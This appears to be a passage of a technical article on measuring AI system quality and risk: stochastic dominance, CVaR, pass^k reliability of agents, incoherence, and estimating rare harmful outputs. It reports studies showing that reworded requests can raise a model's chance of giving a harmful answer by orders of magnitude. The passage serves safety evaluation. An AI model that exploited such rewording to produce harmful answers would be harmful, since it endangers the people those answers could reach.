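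Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (2002), in *Dual Stochastic Dominance and Related Mean-Risk Models*, prove that comparing Q at every share p is equivalent to comparing the area under F up to every score t. This area is the average shortfall below a target of t, counting scores above the target as zero shortfall. A user who loses one unit for every point below the target is risk-averse, because points above the target add nothing. Every increasing concave utility function on a bounded scale is, apart from a constant, a weighted sum of such shortfall penalties. A system with a smaller average shortfall at every target is therefore better for every risk-averse user. Rothschild and Stiglitz use the same shortfall function in their proof.

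When two systems have equal means, Rothschild and Stiglitz show that three descriptions of the riskier one are equivalent:

- Every risk-averse person prefers the other system, or is indifferent.
- Its scores have the same distribution as the other system's scores plus noise, where the noise averages zero at every score.
- It results from moving probability from the middle of the other distribution to both tails, possibly in many steps, without changing the mean.

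*A new characterization of second-order stochastic dominance* (Guan, Huang and Wang, 2024) shows that adding a risk with a negative average in adverse scenarios makes a position less desirable to risk-averse people, even if the risk sometimes pays off. To test an update to an AI system, an evaluator can sort the prompts by the new version's scores, from lowest to highest, and keep a running total of the changes from the old version. If the total never falls below zero, the new version dominates. In the example, if each prompt keeps its position, the changes are +30, −5, 0, 0 and 0, and the running total never drops below 25. This works because the old version's average on its own worst 20% of prompts can't exceed its average on any other 20%, including the 20% the new version handles worst. The same holds for every other share.

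### Where A and B cross

| Share of worst prompts | Q for A | Q for B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.0 | 0.28 | −1.72 |
| 10% | 5.0 | 3.7 | −1.3 |
| 28.6% | 14.3 | 14.3 | 0 |
| 50% | 25.0 | 26.5 | +1.5 |
| 90% | 45.0 | 49.3 | +4.3 |
| 100% | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 |

The lead changes at the same 28.6% level as for CVaR, so neither system has second-order dominance over the other. A has the smaller average shortfall for targets between 7 and 52, and B does for targets between 52 and 100.

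The noise description leads to the same answer without integrals. To turn A into B, noise would have to replace A's scores of 100 with a mixture of 7s and 57s that still averaged 100, which is impossible because both are below 100. Noise can't turn B into A either, because no mixture of 50s and 100s averages 7.

Rothschild and Stiglitz show that risk-averse people disagree whenever two distributions with equal means cross in this way, so more data wouldn't settle which system is better.

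One system can dominate another only if its mean and worst score are both at least as high, so comparing these two numbers can often rule out dominance. In the first section's example, System X had the higher mean and System Y the higher worst score, so neither could dominate. Meeting both conditions doesn't prove dominance, though, since A has the same mean as B and a higher worst score but doesn't dominate it.

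### Summaries that never contradict dominance

An evaluator who needs a single number can at least choose one that never ranks a dominated system higher. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński call a risk measure α-consistent if, whenever one system dominates another in the second order, it also has at least as high a value of

mean − α × risk

As in the previous section, the weight on the absolute semideviation or the semi-standard deviation can be at most 1. Weights up to 1 are also safe for the Gini deviation and for the gap between the mean and CVaR at any tail level. The average shortfall below a fixed target is safe at any weight.

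Standard deviation isn't consistent at any weight, for the same reason it ranked C above A. Quantiles respect first-order dominance but not second-order dominance. For example, a system that scores 55 on every prompt second-order dominates B, whose scores vary around the same mean. But B's 5% quantile is 57, so comparing 5% quantiles would favor B.

Consistent summaries can still disagree with one another when neither system dominates.

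| Summary | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean − absolute semideviation | 50.5 | 53.1 | B |
| Mean − Gini deviation | 50.5 | 53.1 | B |
| Mean − semi-standard deviation | 50.3 | 45.4 | A |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 50 | 37 | A |

Two of these measures can be seen on a graph of Q. For a system with no variation, Q is a straight line from zero to the mean. For any other system with the same mean, Q sags below that line. The largest vertical gap between the line and the curve is the absolute semideviation, and twice the area between them is the Gini deviation. These two measures are equal here because A and B each have only two possible scores. Each measure reduces the whole curve to one feature, which is why Ogryczak and Ruszczyński's *From Stochastic Dominance to Mean-Risk Models* (1997) warns that mean-risk models can't represent all risk-averse preferences.

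### "Almost" dominance

Strict dominance is often too demanding. Leshno and Levy give the example of choosing between one dollar for certain and a gamble that pays a million dollars with 99% probability and nothing otherwise. Almost everyone would take the gamble, but it doesn't dominate the certain dollar, because someone with no use for more than one dollar would refuse it. Similarly, a system that scores 100 on 4,999 prompts and 0 on one can't dominate a system that always scores 1.

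Their solution is to allow small violations. They divide the area where the preferred option is behind by the total area between the two distributions, and accept the option if this violation ratio is below a threshold, ε. Nitsure and colleagues adapt the idea to integrated quantiles. For B over A, their ratio is

ε = ∫ (Q_A − Q_B)² where A leads / ∫ (Q_A − Q_B)² over all levels

It is 0 if B dominates A and 1 if A dominates B. A lower threshold is stricter.

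The table of Q gives the pieces. A's lead grows at a rate of 43 up to the 4% level, where it reaches 1.72, then shrinks at a rate of 7 until the curves cross. B's lead then grows at a rate of 7 to 4.3 at the 90% level and falls steadily to zero at 100%. The squared areas are:

- where A leads: 43² × 0.04³/3 + 1.72³/(3 × 7) = 0.039 + 0.242 = 0.282
- where B leads: 4.3³/(3 × 7) + 4.3² × 0.1/3 = 3.786 + 0.616 = 4.402

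The violation ratio for B over A is therefore 0.282/4.684, or about 0.06. This is below the thresholds of 0.08, 0.25 and 0.4 that Nitsure and colleagues use, so B almost dominates A at all three, even though B scores 7 on one prompt in 25.

This happens because Q multiplies the depth of a failure by how often it happens. B's failures score 43 points below A's results, but at the 4% level B's Q is only 1.72 below A's. Squaring the differences makes that gap count for even less against B's lead of 4.3 at higher levels. The integral also weights every level equally, and most levels are far above the tail.

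This problem gets worse as failures become rarer. A system that scores 0 on 1% of prompts and about 55.6 on the rest also has a mean of 55. Its worst answers are worse than B's, but its violation ratio against A is only about 0.001. A small ratio doesn't rule out rare, severe failures, so an evaluator who worries about them has to examine the lowest scores separately.

### Who counts as "most" users?

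The argument for almost dominance is that it leaves out only extreme preferences. For the second-order version, Leshno and Levy count a preference as extreme if the curvature of its utility function (the size of the second derivative) varies too much over the scale. At a threshold of ε, the largest curvature may be at most 1/ε − 1 times the smallest. This excludes logarithmic utility, whose curvature is about 200 times as large at a score of 7 as at 100. It also excludes square-root utility, for which the ratio is about 54, even though a user with that utility is only mildly risk-averse and slightly prefers A.

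The theorem also had an error. Tzeng, Huang and Shih (2013), in *Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance*, found a counterexample and proposed a new definition. A and B are another counterexample. By Leshno and Levy's definition, the violation ratio for B over A is 1/7, so everyone whose curvature varies by a factor of six or less should prefer B. But a user whose curvature is five times as large below 52 as above it prefers A. Under the new definition, the ratio is 3/11, which lowers the limit to 8/3, and everyone within that limit prefers B.

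| Version | Quantity compared | Ratio for B over A | Thresholds at which B almost dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitsure and colleagues | Integrated quantiles, squared gaps | 0.06 | 0.08, 0.25, 0.4 |
| Leshno and Levy | Cumulative distributions | 0.14 | 0.25, 0.4 |
| Tzeng and colleagues | Areas under the cumulative distributions | 0.27 | 0.4 |

A threshold means little unless evaluators state which version of the ratio they used. High thresholds also bring back an older problem, because as ε approaches 0.5, the only risk-averse users left in Leshno and Levy's group are those with quadratic utility, who care only about the mean and variance. Under the corrected definition, if two systems have equal means, the one with the lower variance always has a ratio below 0.5.

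Leshno and Levy accept that the threshold is subjective and suggest measuring it. A researcher would show people two gambles, raise the best prize in one until 95% of people chose that gamble, and then calculate the ratio. An evaluator could do the same by showing pairs of score distributions to the people who will use the system. The threshold would probably differ between a writing assistant and a medical one.

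*Almost Stochastic Dominance for Most Risk-Averse Decision Makers* proposes another relaxation, which explicitly excludes extremely risk-averse utility functions. That may suit an investment adviser, but in a safety evaluation, users with those utility functions are the ones who would object most to B's failures.

*Subdifferentials of Convex Operators Valued in the Space of Integrable Functions* (2025), a mathematical paper on risk-averse optimisation, requires dominance only over a chosen interval of levels. A dominates B at all levels up to 28.6%, and B dominates A at all higher levels. Choosing an interval seems more suitable for AI evaluation than using an area ratio, because the evaluator has to state which part of the distribution matters, and better results on many ordinary prompts can't offset disastrous ones in the tail.

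### Ranking several systems without a threshold

A single threshold may not produce a clear order among many systems. Nitsure and colleagues therefore propose relative dominance, which averages each system's violation ratios against all the others and ranks the lowest average first. With only two systems, this is the same as using a threshold of 0.5. The two ratios in a pair add to 1, so the method always produces a winner unless they tie.

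They also define a first-order version, which uses squared gaps between the quantiles themselves. The two versions give very different results for A, B and C.

| System | Average first-order ratio | Rank | Average second-order ratio | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.07 | 1 | 0.47 | 2 |
| B | 0.74 | 3 | 0.05 | 1 |
| C | 0.69 | 2 | 0.98 | 3 |

B comes last in the first-order ranking and first in the second-order ranking, which is meant to be the risk-averse version. Exact first-order dominance always implies second-order dominance, but relaxed first-order dominance does not imply relaxed second-order dominance. When A is compared directly with B, its first-order violation ratio is 0.14, so A almost dominates B at thresholds of 0.25 and 0.4. Most of A's advantage in that comparison comes from its scores of 100, and less than a third comes from B's failures.

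Squaring the gaps also allows one system to almost dominate another without having a higher mean. Leshno and Levy prove that first-order almost dominance under their definition, which uses unsquared gaps, requires a higher mean. A and B have equal means, so their unsquared ratio is exactly 0.5 and neither almost dominates the other.

Relative rankings also depend on which systems are compared. If twenty more systems identical to C were added, A would overtake B in the second-order ranking, even though neither A nor B had changed.

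### Combining several metrics

Evaluators often have several scores for each answer, on scales that don't match. Nitsure and colleagues combine them into a "metrics portfolio". They pool the results of all models, replace each score with its percentile in that pool, and take a weighted geometric mean of the percentiles:

R = exp( Σ λᵢ ln Fᵢ(mᵢ) )

where mᵢ is the score on metric i, Fᵢ(mᵢ) is the share of pooled scores at or below it, and λᵢ is the metric's weight. The weights add up to 1. With two equally weighted metrics, an answer at the 90th percentile on one and the 10th on the other gets √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, while an answer at the 50th percentile on both gets 0.5. A very poor result on one metric therefore costs a lot.

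Percentiles remove the mismatch in units, but they change what risk aversion means. Pooling equal numbers of results from A and B gives these percentiles:

| Original score | Percentile in the pool |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 0.47 |
| 57 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 1.00 |

On the percentile scale, the difference between 7 and 50 is slightly smaller than the difference between 50 and 57. The CVaR of the worst 10%, which was 50 for A and 37 for B on the original scores, is 0.47 for A and 0.58 for B on the percentiles, so it now favours B. The two Q curves cross at about 8% instead of 28.6%. The percentile gap between a disaster and an ordinary answer depends only on how many other results fall between them, however harmful the disaster is.

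This doesn't affect first-order dominance on a single metric, but it can affect second-order dominance. The distances between percentiles also change whenever someone adds a model to the pool. A user who knows how much worse a score of 7 is than a score of 50 would do better to build that difference into the scale before testing for dominance.

### Results on language models

Nitsure and colleagues tested these methods on models that are now several years old. In the first experiment, they ranked 12 models on 5,000 instructions, using eight automatic metrics that compare each answer with a reference answer. They also ranked the models by ChatGPT's judgments of the same answers. The second-order portfolio ranking agreed fairly closely with the ChatGPT ranking, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of between 0.7 and 0.75, although ChatGPT was only a stand-in for human judges.

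They contrast this with the mean win rate, which leaderboards such as HELM use. It is usually the share of other models that a model beats on average score, averaged over the metrics, so a narrow win counts as much as a large one. Flan-T5 came sixth of the 12 by mean win rate but close to last by every other method. Nitsure and colleagues attribute the difference to Flan-T5's heavy lower tail, which a count of wins doesn't capture.

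That may be right, but the first-order ranking, which gives no special weight to the lower tail, also put Flan-T5 near the bottom. The mean win rate could have been misleading simply because it ignores the size of each win and loss. The result is a good argument against counting wins, but weaker evidence that second-order tests find risks that first-order tests miss.

The second experiment measured toxic language in five open models. Each model wrote ten completions for each of about 10,000 highly toxic prompts and 10,000 harmless ones. An automatic classifier scored the text on six kinds of toxicity, and the researchers reversed the scale so that higher scores meant less toxic text. On the combined prompts, the first- and second-order tests ranked the models in the same order from least to most toxic.

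| Model | Completion scored alone | Prompt and completion scored together |
|---|---|---|
| MPT 30B | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3 | 4 |
| Falcon 40B | 4 | 2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5 | 5 |

The choice of text to score affected the ranking more than the order of dominance did, moving Falcon from fourth place to second. The mix of prompts also mattered. When the researchers scored only the completions, MPT stood out on the toxic prompts and Llama 2 7B on the harmless ones. Few products receive highly toxic text in half their prompts, so a developer would need to repeat the comparison with a more realistic mix.

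## What changes when a system is used many times?

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using software, for example to change a flight booking. A company that lets an agent handle thousands of bookings needs to know both its average success rate and whether it succeeds every time it gets the same request.

### At least one success or nothing but successes

Suppose an agent attempts each task k times, independently, and succeeds on a given task with probability p. Two metrics describe the result:

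- pass@k is the probability that at least one of the k attempts succeeds. It is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over all tasks.
- pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed. It is the average of p^k over all tasks.

Pass@k and pass^k both equal the average success rate when k is 1. As k grows, pass@k rises or stays level, while pass^k falls or stays level.

Programmers use pass@k for code generation, where they can run tests on every attempt and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where every attempt affects a real customer. In the benchmark, a second language model plays the customer, and a program checks whether the agent left the company's database in the correct state. The simulated customer's messages vary from run to run, so differences between runs of the same task reflect the wording of the request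 as well as chance. GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of the retail tasks on average, but its pass^8, the chance that it succeeds in all eight attempts at a task, was only about 25%.

If GPT-4o had a 61% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would have succeeded eight times out of eight on only about 2% of tasks (0.61⁸), far less than 25%. It must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

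Newer agents still show a gap between average success and repeated success. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 323 tasks in simulated versions of three Tencent products. The best model, Kimi-K3, had an average success rate of 73.8%, but no model reached a pass^3 of 60%. Letting the agents write and run code improved their accuracy, but pass^3 stayed below 70%.

To estimate pass^k from n runs of a task with c successes, Yao and colleagues calculate

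C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. This is the share of all groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With four successes in five runs, there are ten groups of three and four of them leave out the failure, so the estimate of pass^3 is 0.4. Cubing the observed success rate would give 0.51, and that shortcut is too high on average because cubing magnifies overestimates of p more than underestimates.

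### Two agents with the same average

Two agents can both succeed 80% of the time but differ in consistency. An erratic agent has an 80% chance of solving any task each time it tries, while a predictable agent always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the others.

| k | Erratic agent, pass@k | Erratic agent, pass^k | Predictable agent, both metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
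| 2 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| 8 | almost 1 | 0.17 | 0.80 |

At k = 2, the two metrics depend only on the mean success rate, m, and the average variance between runs of the same task, W, which is the average of p(1−p):

pass@2 = m + W

pass^2 = m − W

For pass/fail results with mean m, the total variance is m(1−m), so at a given mean, less variance between runs means more variance between tasks. pass^2 therefore rises with variance between tasks and falls with variance between runs, while pass@2 does the opposite. The same is true for any larger k. If an agent becomes slightly better at a task it usually passes and equally worse at one it usually fails, pass^k rises and pass@k falls.

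Pass^k can rank agents in the opposite order from the risk-averse metrics in the previous two sections. If we score each task by its success rate, the erratic agent gets 0.8 on every task and the predictable agent gets either 1 or 0. The erratic agent then has second-order dominance, and its CVaR for the worst 10% of tasks is 0.8, compared with 0 for the predictable agent. But the predictable agent scores higher on pass^k. Which ranking is more useful depends on whether the same task will be repeated. A customer who brings one random task to either agent has an 80% chance of success. A company that needs the same task done correctly every day is better off with the predictable agent, provided the agent can do that task. The company can send the 20% of tasks that the agent can't do to its staff.

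The choice of k can also change which agent ranks higher. At k = 2, the erratic agent scores 0.64, and an agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks scores 0.60. At k = 3, the erratic agent falls to 0.51, while the other stays at 0.60. Ideally, k should reflect how many times in a row a user needs the task to succeed.

Unlike a penalty on standard deviation, pass^k never falls when the success rate on a task rises, but dividing it by the average success rate removes this advantage. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts this type of test to Southeast Asian languages, measures robustness as pass^3 divided by pass@1. The predictable agent scores 1, the maximum. If it learned to solve its remaining tasks half the time, its average would rise to 0.90 and its pass^3 to 0.825, but the ratio would fall to 0.92.

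### Have agents become more reliable?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The tests used GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve searching the web and working with files, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. The other 24 were left out because earlier researchers had found errors in them. The agents attempted each task five times in its original wording. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations.

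The study's twelve metrics fall into four groups: consistency between runs; robustness to paraphrases, tool failures and changes in data format; predictability, meaning how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results; and safety. The overall reliability score is the average of the scores for the first three groups.

Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Nearly all the models already handled tool failures and changed data formats well, so those two metrics, which make up two ninths of the overall score, had little room to rise. This may partly explain the small overall gain. Agents' estimates of their own success rates improved noticeably, but consistency between runs stayed low.

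Prompt robustness still separated the models clearly. This metric is accuracy on the paraphrases divided by accuracy on the original wording, capped at 1. Most recent models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a misreading does limited damage on τ-bench because only a few actions are possible, whereas on GAIA it can lead an agent to run an entirely different search.

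The ratio probably understates the effect of wording, because it captures only what Sadrieh calls global variation. A model would still score 1 if paraphrasing made it fail a fifth of all the tasks but pass a different fifth that it had failed before. The consistency scores, though low, may also be too high, because the researchers turned off deliberate randomness in the models that allowed it, and agents in ordinary use may run with it on.

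### How an agent that always fails can be consistent

For whether an agent gets the same result each time, Rabanser and colleagues use

outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)²

| Success rate on a task | Consistency |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

An agent that fails every time gets a perfect consistency score. If its success rate improves from 0.1 to 0.5, its score falls from 0.64 to 0. For a success rate p, the score is (2p − 1)², which equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), or one minus four times the variance of a pass/fail outcome. It therefore has the faults of other variance measures. Some of the study's results may reflect this. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and some models became more consistent on harder GAIA tasks, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to repeated failure.

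They keep consistency separate from accuracy because, at the same accuracy, a fixed set of failures is easier to debug and guard against than failures that change from run to run. They answer the objection that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway by arguing that reliability is guaranteed only at 100% accuracy, which current agents are far from reaching.

This is a good argument for comparing the consistency of equally accurate agents. When m is fixed, outcome consistency and pass^2 both depend only on W, so they rank agents the same way. The argument is less convincing when accuracy differs, because the lowest possible score depends on accuracy. An agent with 90% accuracy can't score below 0.64, while one with 50% accuracy can score 0. The paper describes the score as adjusted for the largest variance possible at a given accuracy, but the formula divides by 0.25, the largest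 variance possible across all accuracies. Dividing by m(1−m) would match the description, and would give the erratic agent 0 and the predictable agent 1 whatever their average.

Scoring agents on five runs also makes them look more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0 for consistency, but it can't succeed in exactly half of five runs, and its expected score is 0.2.

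These problems have a limited effect on the overall reliability score, because outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of it. If outcome consistency fell from 0.64 to 0, the total would drop by 0.07.

### Why safety has its own score

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall average because averaging could hide rare disasters. Their example is an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. They recommend treating safety as a hard constraint, so that good results elsewhere can't make up for unsafe behavior.

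But the safety score is itself an average:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

The most severe violations count as 1 and the mildest as 0.25, so an agent with a catastrophic violation on 1% of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one with a trivial violation on 4%. A user who wants a hard constraint would do better to set it on the rate of severe violations alone. Severe violations were rare in the study, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Newer models broke rules much less often than older ones.

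### Incoherence as a diagnosis

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure a different property of failures. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. Incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if its mistakes are entirely random.

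In a simple version that scores success as 1 and failure as 0, a task with success rate p has a bias² of (1−p)², a variance of p(1−p) and a total error of 1−p. Its incoherence, which is the variance divided by the total error, is therefore p. An agent has an incoherence of 0.9 on a task it completes 90% of the time and 0.1 on a task it completes 10% of the time. Over all tasks, the erratic agent has an incoherence of 0.8 and the predictable agent 0, although they fail equally often.

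Low incoherence therefore doesn't show that a model performs well, and incoherence can rise even when both bias and variance fall. Suppose a developer reduces a model's bias² from 0.15 to 0.02 and its variance from 0.05 to 0.04. Total error falls from 0.20 to 0.06, but incoherence, the share of error due to variance, rises from 25% to 67%. Hägele and colleagues say explicitly that they want to know what errors look like, not how often they occur.

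The measure is useful for choosing a remedy, because running a model several times and combining the answers reduces variance but can't remove bias. On a yes/no question, a majority vote over three runs would raise the erratic agent's success rate from 80% to about 90% and leave the predictable agent's unchanged. Hägele and colleagues found that combining runs made errors less incoherent, but they note that this may be impractical when an agent's actions are irreversible. For example, an agent can't send the same payment three times to compare the results.

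One study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 on exam questions, programming tasks and safety questions. Errors became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning or acting. Larger models' errors were less incoherent than smaller models' on easy tasks, but equally or more incoherent on hard ones. The method needs a well-defined correct answer, so these results provide little evidence about open-ended behaviour.

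### How rare failures add up

Probabilities in the rest of this section refer to failures, so lower is better. If each query has an independent probability ε of causing a failure, then over n queries

expected number of failures = nε

probability of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − ε)^n

For a failure rate of one in a million:

| Number of queries | Expected failures | Probability of at least one |
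|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

The expected number of failures and the probability of at least one failure are almost equal when both are small, but they diverge as the number of uses grows. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) treats them as the same in an example with a million queries a day. The average of one failure a day is correct, but about 37% of days would have no failures.

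Failure rates differ between queries, and the dangerous queries may be too rare to appear in a test. Suppose one query in 10,000 causes a failure half the time, and each of the rest has a one-in-a-million chance of causing one. The average failure rate is then about 51 in a million. A test of 1,000 random queries has a 90% chance of missing all the dangerous ones. Even if the evaluator measured the failure rate of each tested query perfectly, the estimate would usually be one in a million, about 50 times too low. Over 100,000 queries, the evaluator would expect 0.1 failures, but the actual average would be about 5.

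Failures may also not be independent, and multiplying failure rates is then misleading. If a developer has a second agent check the first, and each misses 10% of errors, only 1% will get past both, provided their misses are independent. In the worst case, the second agent misses exactly the same errors as the first, and the combined figure is still 10%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), a review of methods from reliability engineering, cites experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together.

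### Forecasting from a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the risk from queries that a test was too small to include. For each test query, they estimate the probability, however small, that the model will respond with the unwanted behaviour. The highest probability in a sample of 1,000 queries is usually greater than the highest in a sample of 100, and on a suitably transformed scale this increase follows roughly a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected in use.

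The main experiments used generated requests for dangerous chemical and biological information to forecast how the riskiest query would behave in samples of up to 90,000. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes tested.

The forecasts' average error over all sample sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities instead of a line to the highest ones, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method. This matters because an underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe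 model.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes little compute but misses other texts that give the same information. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled full answers and checked them for key terms. Its forecasts for the riskiest query were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average.

Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while popular models receive billions of queries. They also assumed that future queries would come from the same source as the test queries, which would not hold if attackers learned from their failures.

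### Estimating the probability of a harmful answer

The forecasts require a failure probability for each query, and measuring a very small probability by brute force takes a huge number of samples. Angell and colleagues first showed how many failures a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the models' safety training. For each request, they recorded each model's default answer and then 10,000 randomly sampled ones.

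| Model | Requests with a harmful default answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Phi-4 look almost equally safe in the first column and very different in the second. Another model judged the answers, and its mistakes also add up over 10,000 samples. If it wrongly flagged an average of one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have at least one harmful answer. The much lower figure for Olmo suggests the judge's mistakes aren't the main explanation, unless some models' refusals are harder to judge than others'.

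To avoid taking so many samples, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. They alter the model's internal activity so that it produces harmful answers more often, sample from the altered version, and then correct for the change:

estimated probability = average of (harm × probability under the original model / probability under the altered model)

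Harm is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and each was 1,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original. The estimated rate of harmful answers from the original model is 50/500 × 1/1,000, or one in 10,000. At that rate, an evaluator who drew 500 samples from the original model would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

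The method's estimates generally matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The evidence is weaker for rarer events. The comparison left out requests for which brute force found no harmful answer in 10,000 samples, so it can't confirm the much smaller probabilities the method also produces.

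Angell and colleagues then used the method to study the effect of wording. Grok-3 rewrote 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more likely to get a harmful answer. The rewrites often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewrites. A safety test that used only the original wording would almost certainly have recorded a refusal.

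A larger sample of wordings gave much better predictions. Angell and colleagues could use estimates for 30% of the rewrites to reliably predict how likely the remaining 70% were to include a query above a given level of risk. But both groups contained rewrites of the same requests, so this was an easier test than predicting the risk from new topics.

The method requires access to a model's weights (its internal parameters). Most leading developers keep these private, so outside evaluators can't use the method on their models. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single exchanges with models that don't reason at length before answering. They describe how to extend it to reasoning models and longer conversations but haven't yet tested those extensions.

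## How many prompts and runs does a trustworthy estimate need?

Every test uses a limited number of prompts and runs, so an evaluator can only estimate the metrics described so far. A small sample makes an average less precise but doesn't bias it. The spread, worst score, variance and CVaR are harder to estimate, and each tends to have a different kind of error.

### Ten identical templates

Suppose a system answers 70% of questions correctly with every template, and an evaluator tests ten templates on a fresh set of 100 questions each. The result on one question has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so each template's score has a standard error of √(0.21/100), or 4.6 points. The gap between the highest and lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution averages 3.08 standard deviations. The evaluator should therefore expect a gap of about 14 points between the best and worst scores, even though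 the system is equally accurate with all ten templates.

| Identical templates tried | Expected spread (points) | Expected worst score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 67% |
| 5 | 11 | 65% |
| 10 | 14 | 63% |
| 20 | 17 | 61% |
| 100 | 23 | 58% |

Four times as many questions per template would halve these gaps. Karmakar and Chatterjee used 500 questions and four wordings. With that many, this kind of noise would produce a spread of at most about 5 points, so the median spreads they found, from 10 to 46 points, must mostly reflect real differences between wordings.

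When the templates do differ, an untested one could still score lower than the worst one found. If an evaluator picks ten wordings at random, an eleventh picked the same way has a 1 in 11 chance of doing worse than all of them.

Using the same 100 questions for every template prevents some templates from getting easier questions than others, but leaves the randomness between runs. If half of the 0.21 variance comes from differences between questions and half from chance, the expected spread falls from 14 points to 10. Running every question five times would reduce it to about 4.5 points, and the spread would be zero for a model that always repeats its answers.

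Even when every template is tested on the same questions, a template may happen to suit those questions. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, ran 15 open models on MMLU with 100 templates and found that most models had an average spread of around 10 points within a subject. The average subject has about 245 questions. If each template got a fresh set of that size, noise alone would produce a spread of about 15 points at 70% accuracy. Because the templates shared questions, the differences on those questions may well be real, but the best template might not stay the best on new ones.

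### Subtracting the noise from a variance

Noise also inflates the variance between templates, but here the evaluator can remove it:

true variance ≈ observed variance − noise variance

To compute the observed variance, the evaluator should divide the sum of the squared deviations by the number of templates minus one. Dividing by the number of templates makes the result too low on average, by 20% with five templates. If each template gets fresh questions, the noise variance is the average across templates of p(1−p)/(n−1), where p is a template's observed accuracy and n is its number of questions.

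Suppose the ten templates' scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, or a variance of 36. Subtracting the noise variance of about 21 leaves 15 for real differences, which gives a corrected standard deviation of 3.9 points. This figure is still rough. Ten equally good templates would show a standard deviation of 6 points or more about 8% of the time, so the evaluator can't be sure that these templates differ. If the subtraction gives a negative number, evaluators usually report zero.

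When all templates share the same questions, this formula subtracts too much, because it treats differences in question difficulty as noise even though they affect every template alike. The evaluator then has to estimate the noise from repeated runs. With R runs per question, the noise variance is the average of p(1−p)/(R−1) over the questions, divided by the number of questions, where p is now the observed success rate on one question.

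### More prompts or more runs

The squared standard error of an average score is

variance between prompts / number of prompts + variance between runs / total number of runs

An evaluator who can collect 1,000 results might run 1,000 prompts once each or 100 prompts ten times each. If the variance between prompts and the variance between runs of the same prompt are both 0.105, the standard error is 1.4 points with 1,000 prompts and 3.4 with 100. Even unlimited runs on the 100 prompts would only reduce it to 3.2. For estimating an average over the wider population of prompts, new prompts are always at least as good as repeats if they cost the same.

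Measuring consistency on a single prompt requires repeated runs. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) points out that checking one answer gives an unbiased estimate of an agent's success rate on a query, but that this estimate is noisiest when the agent succeeds about half the time.

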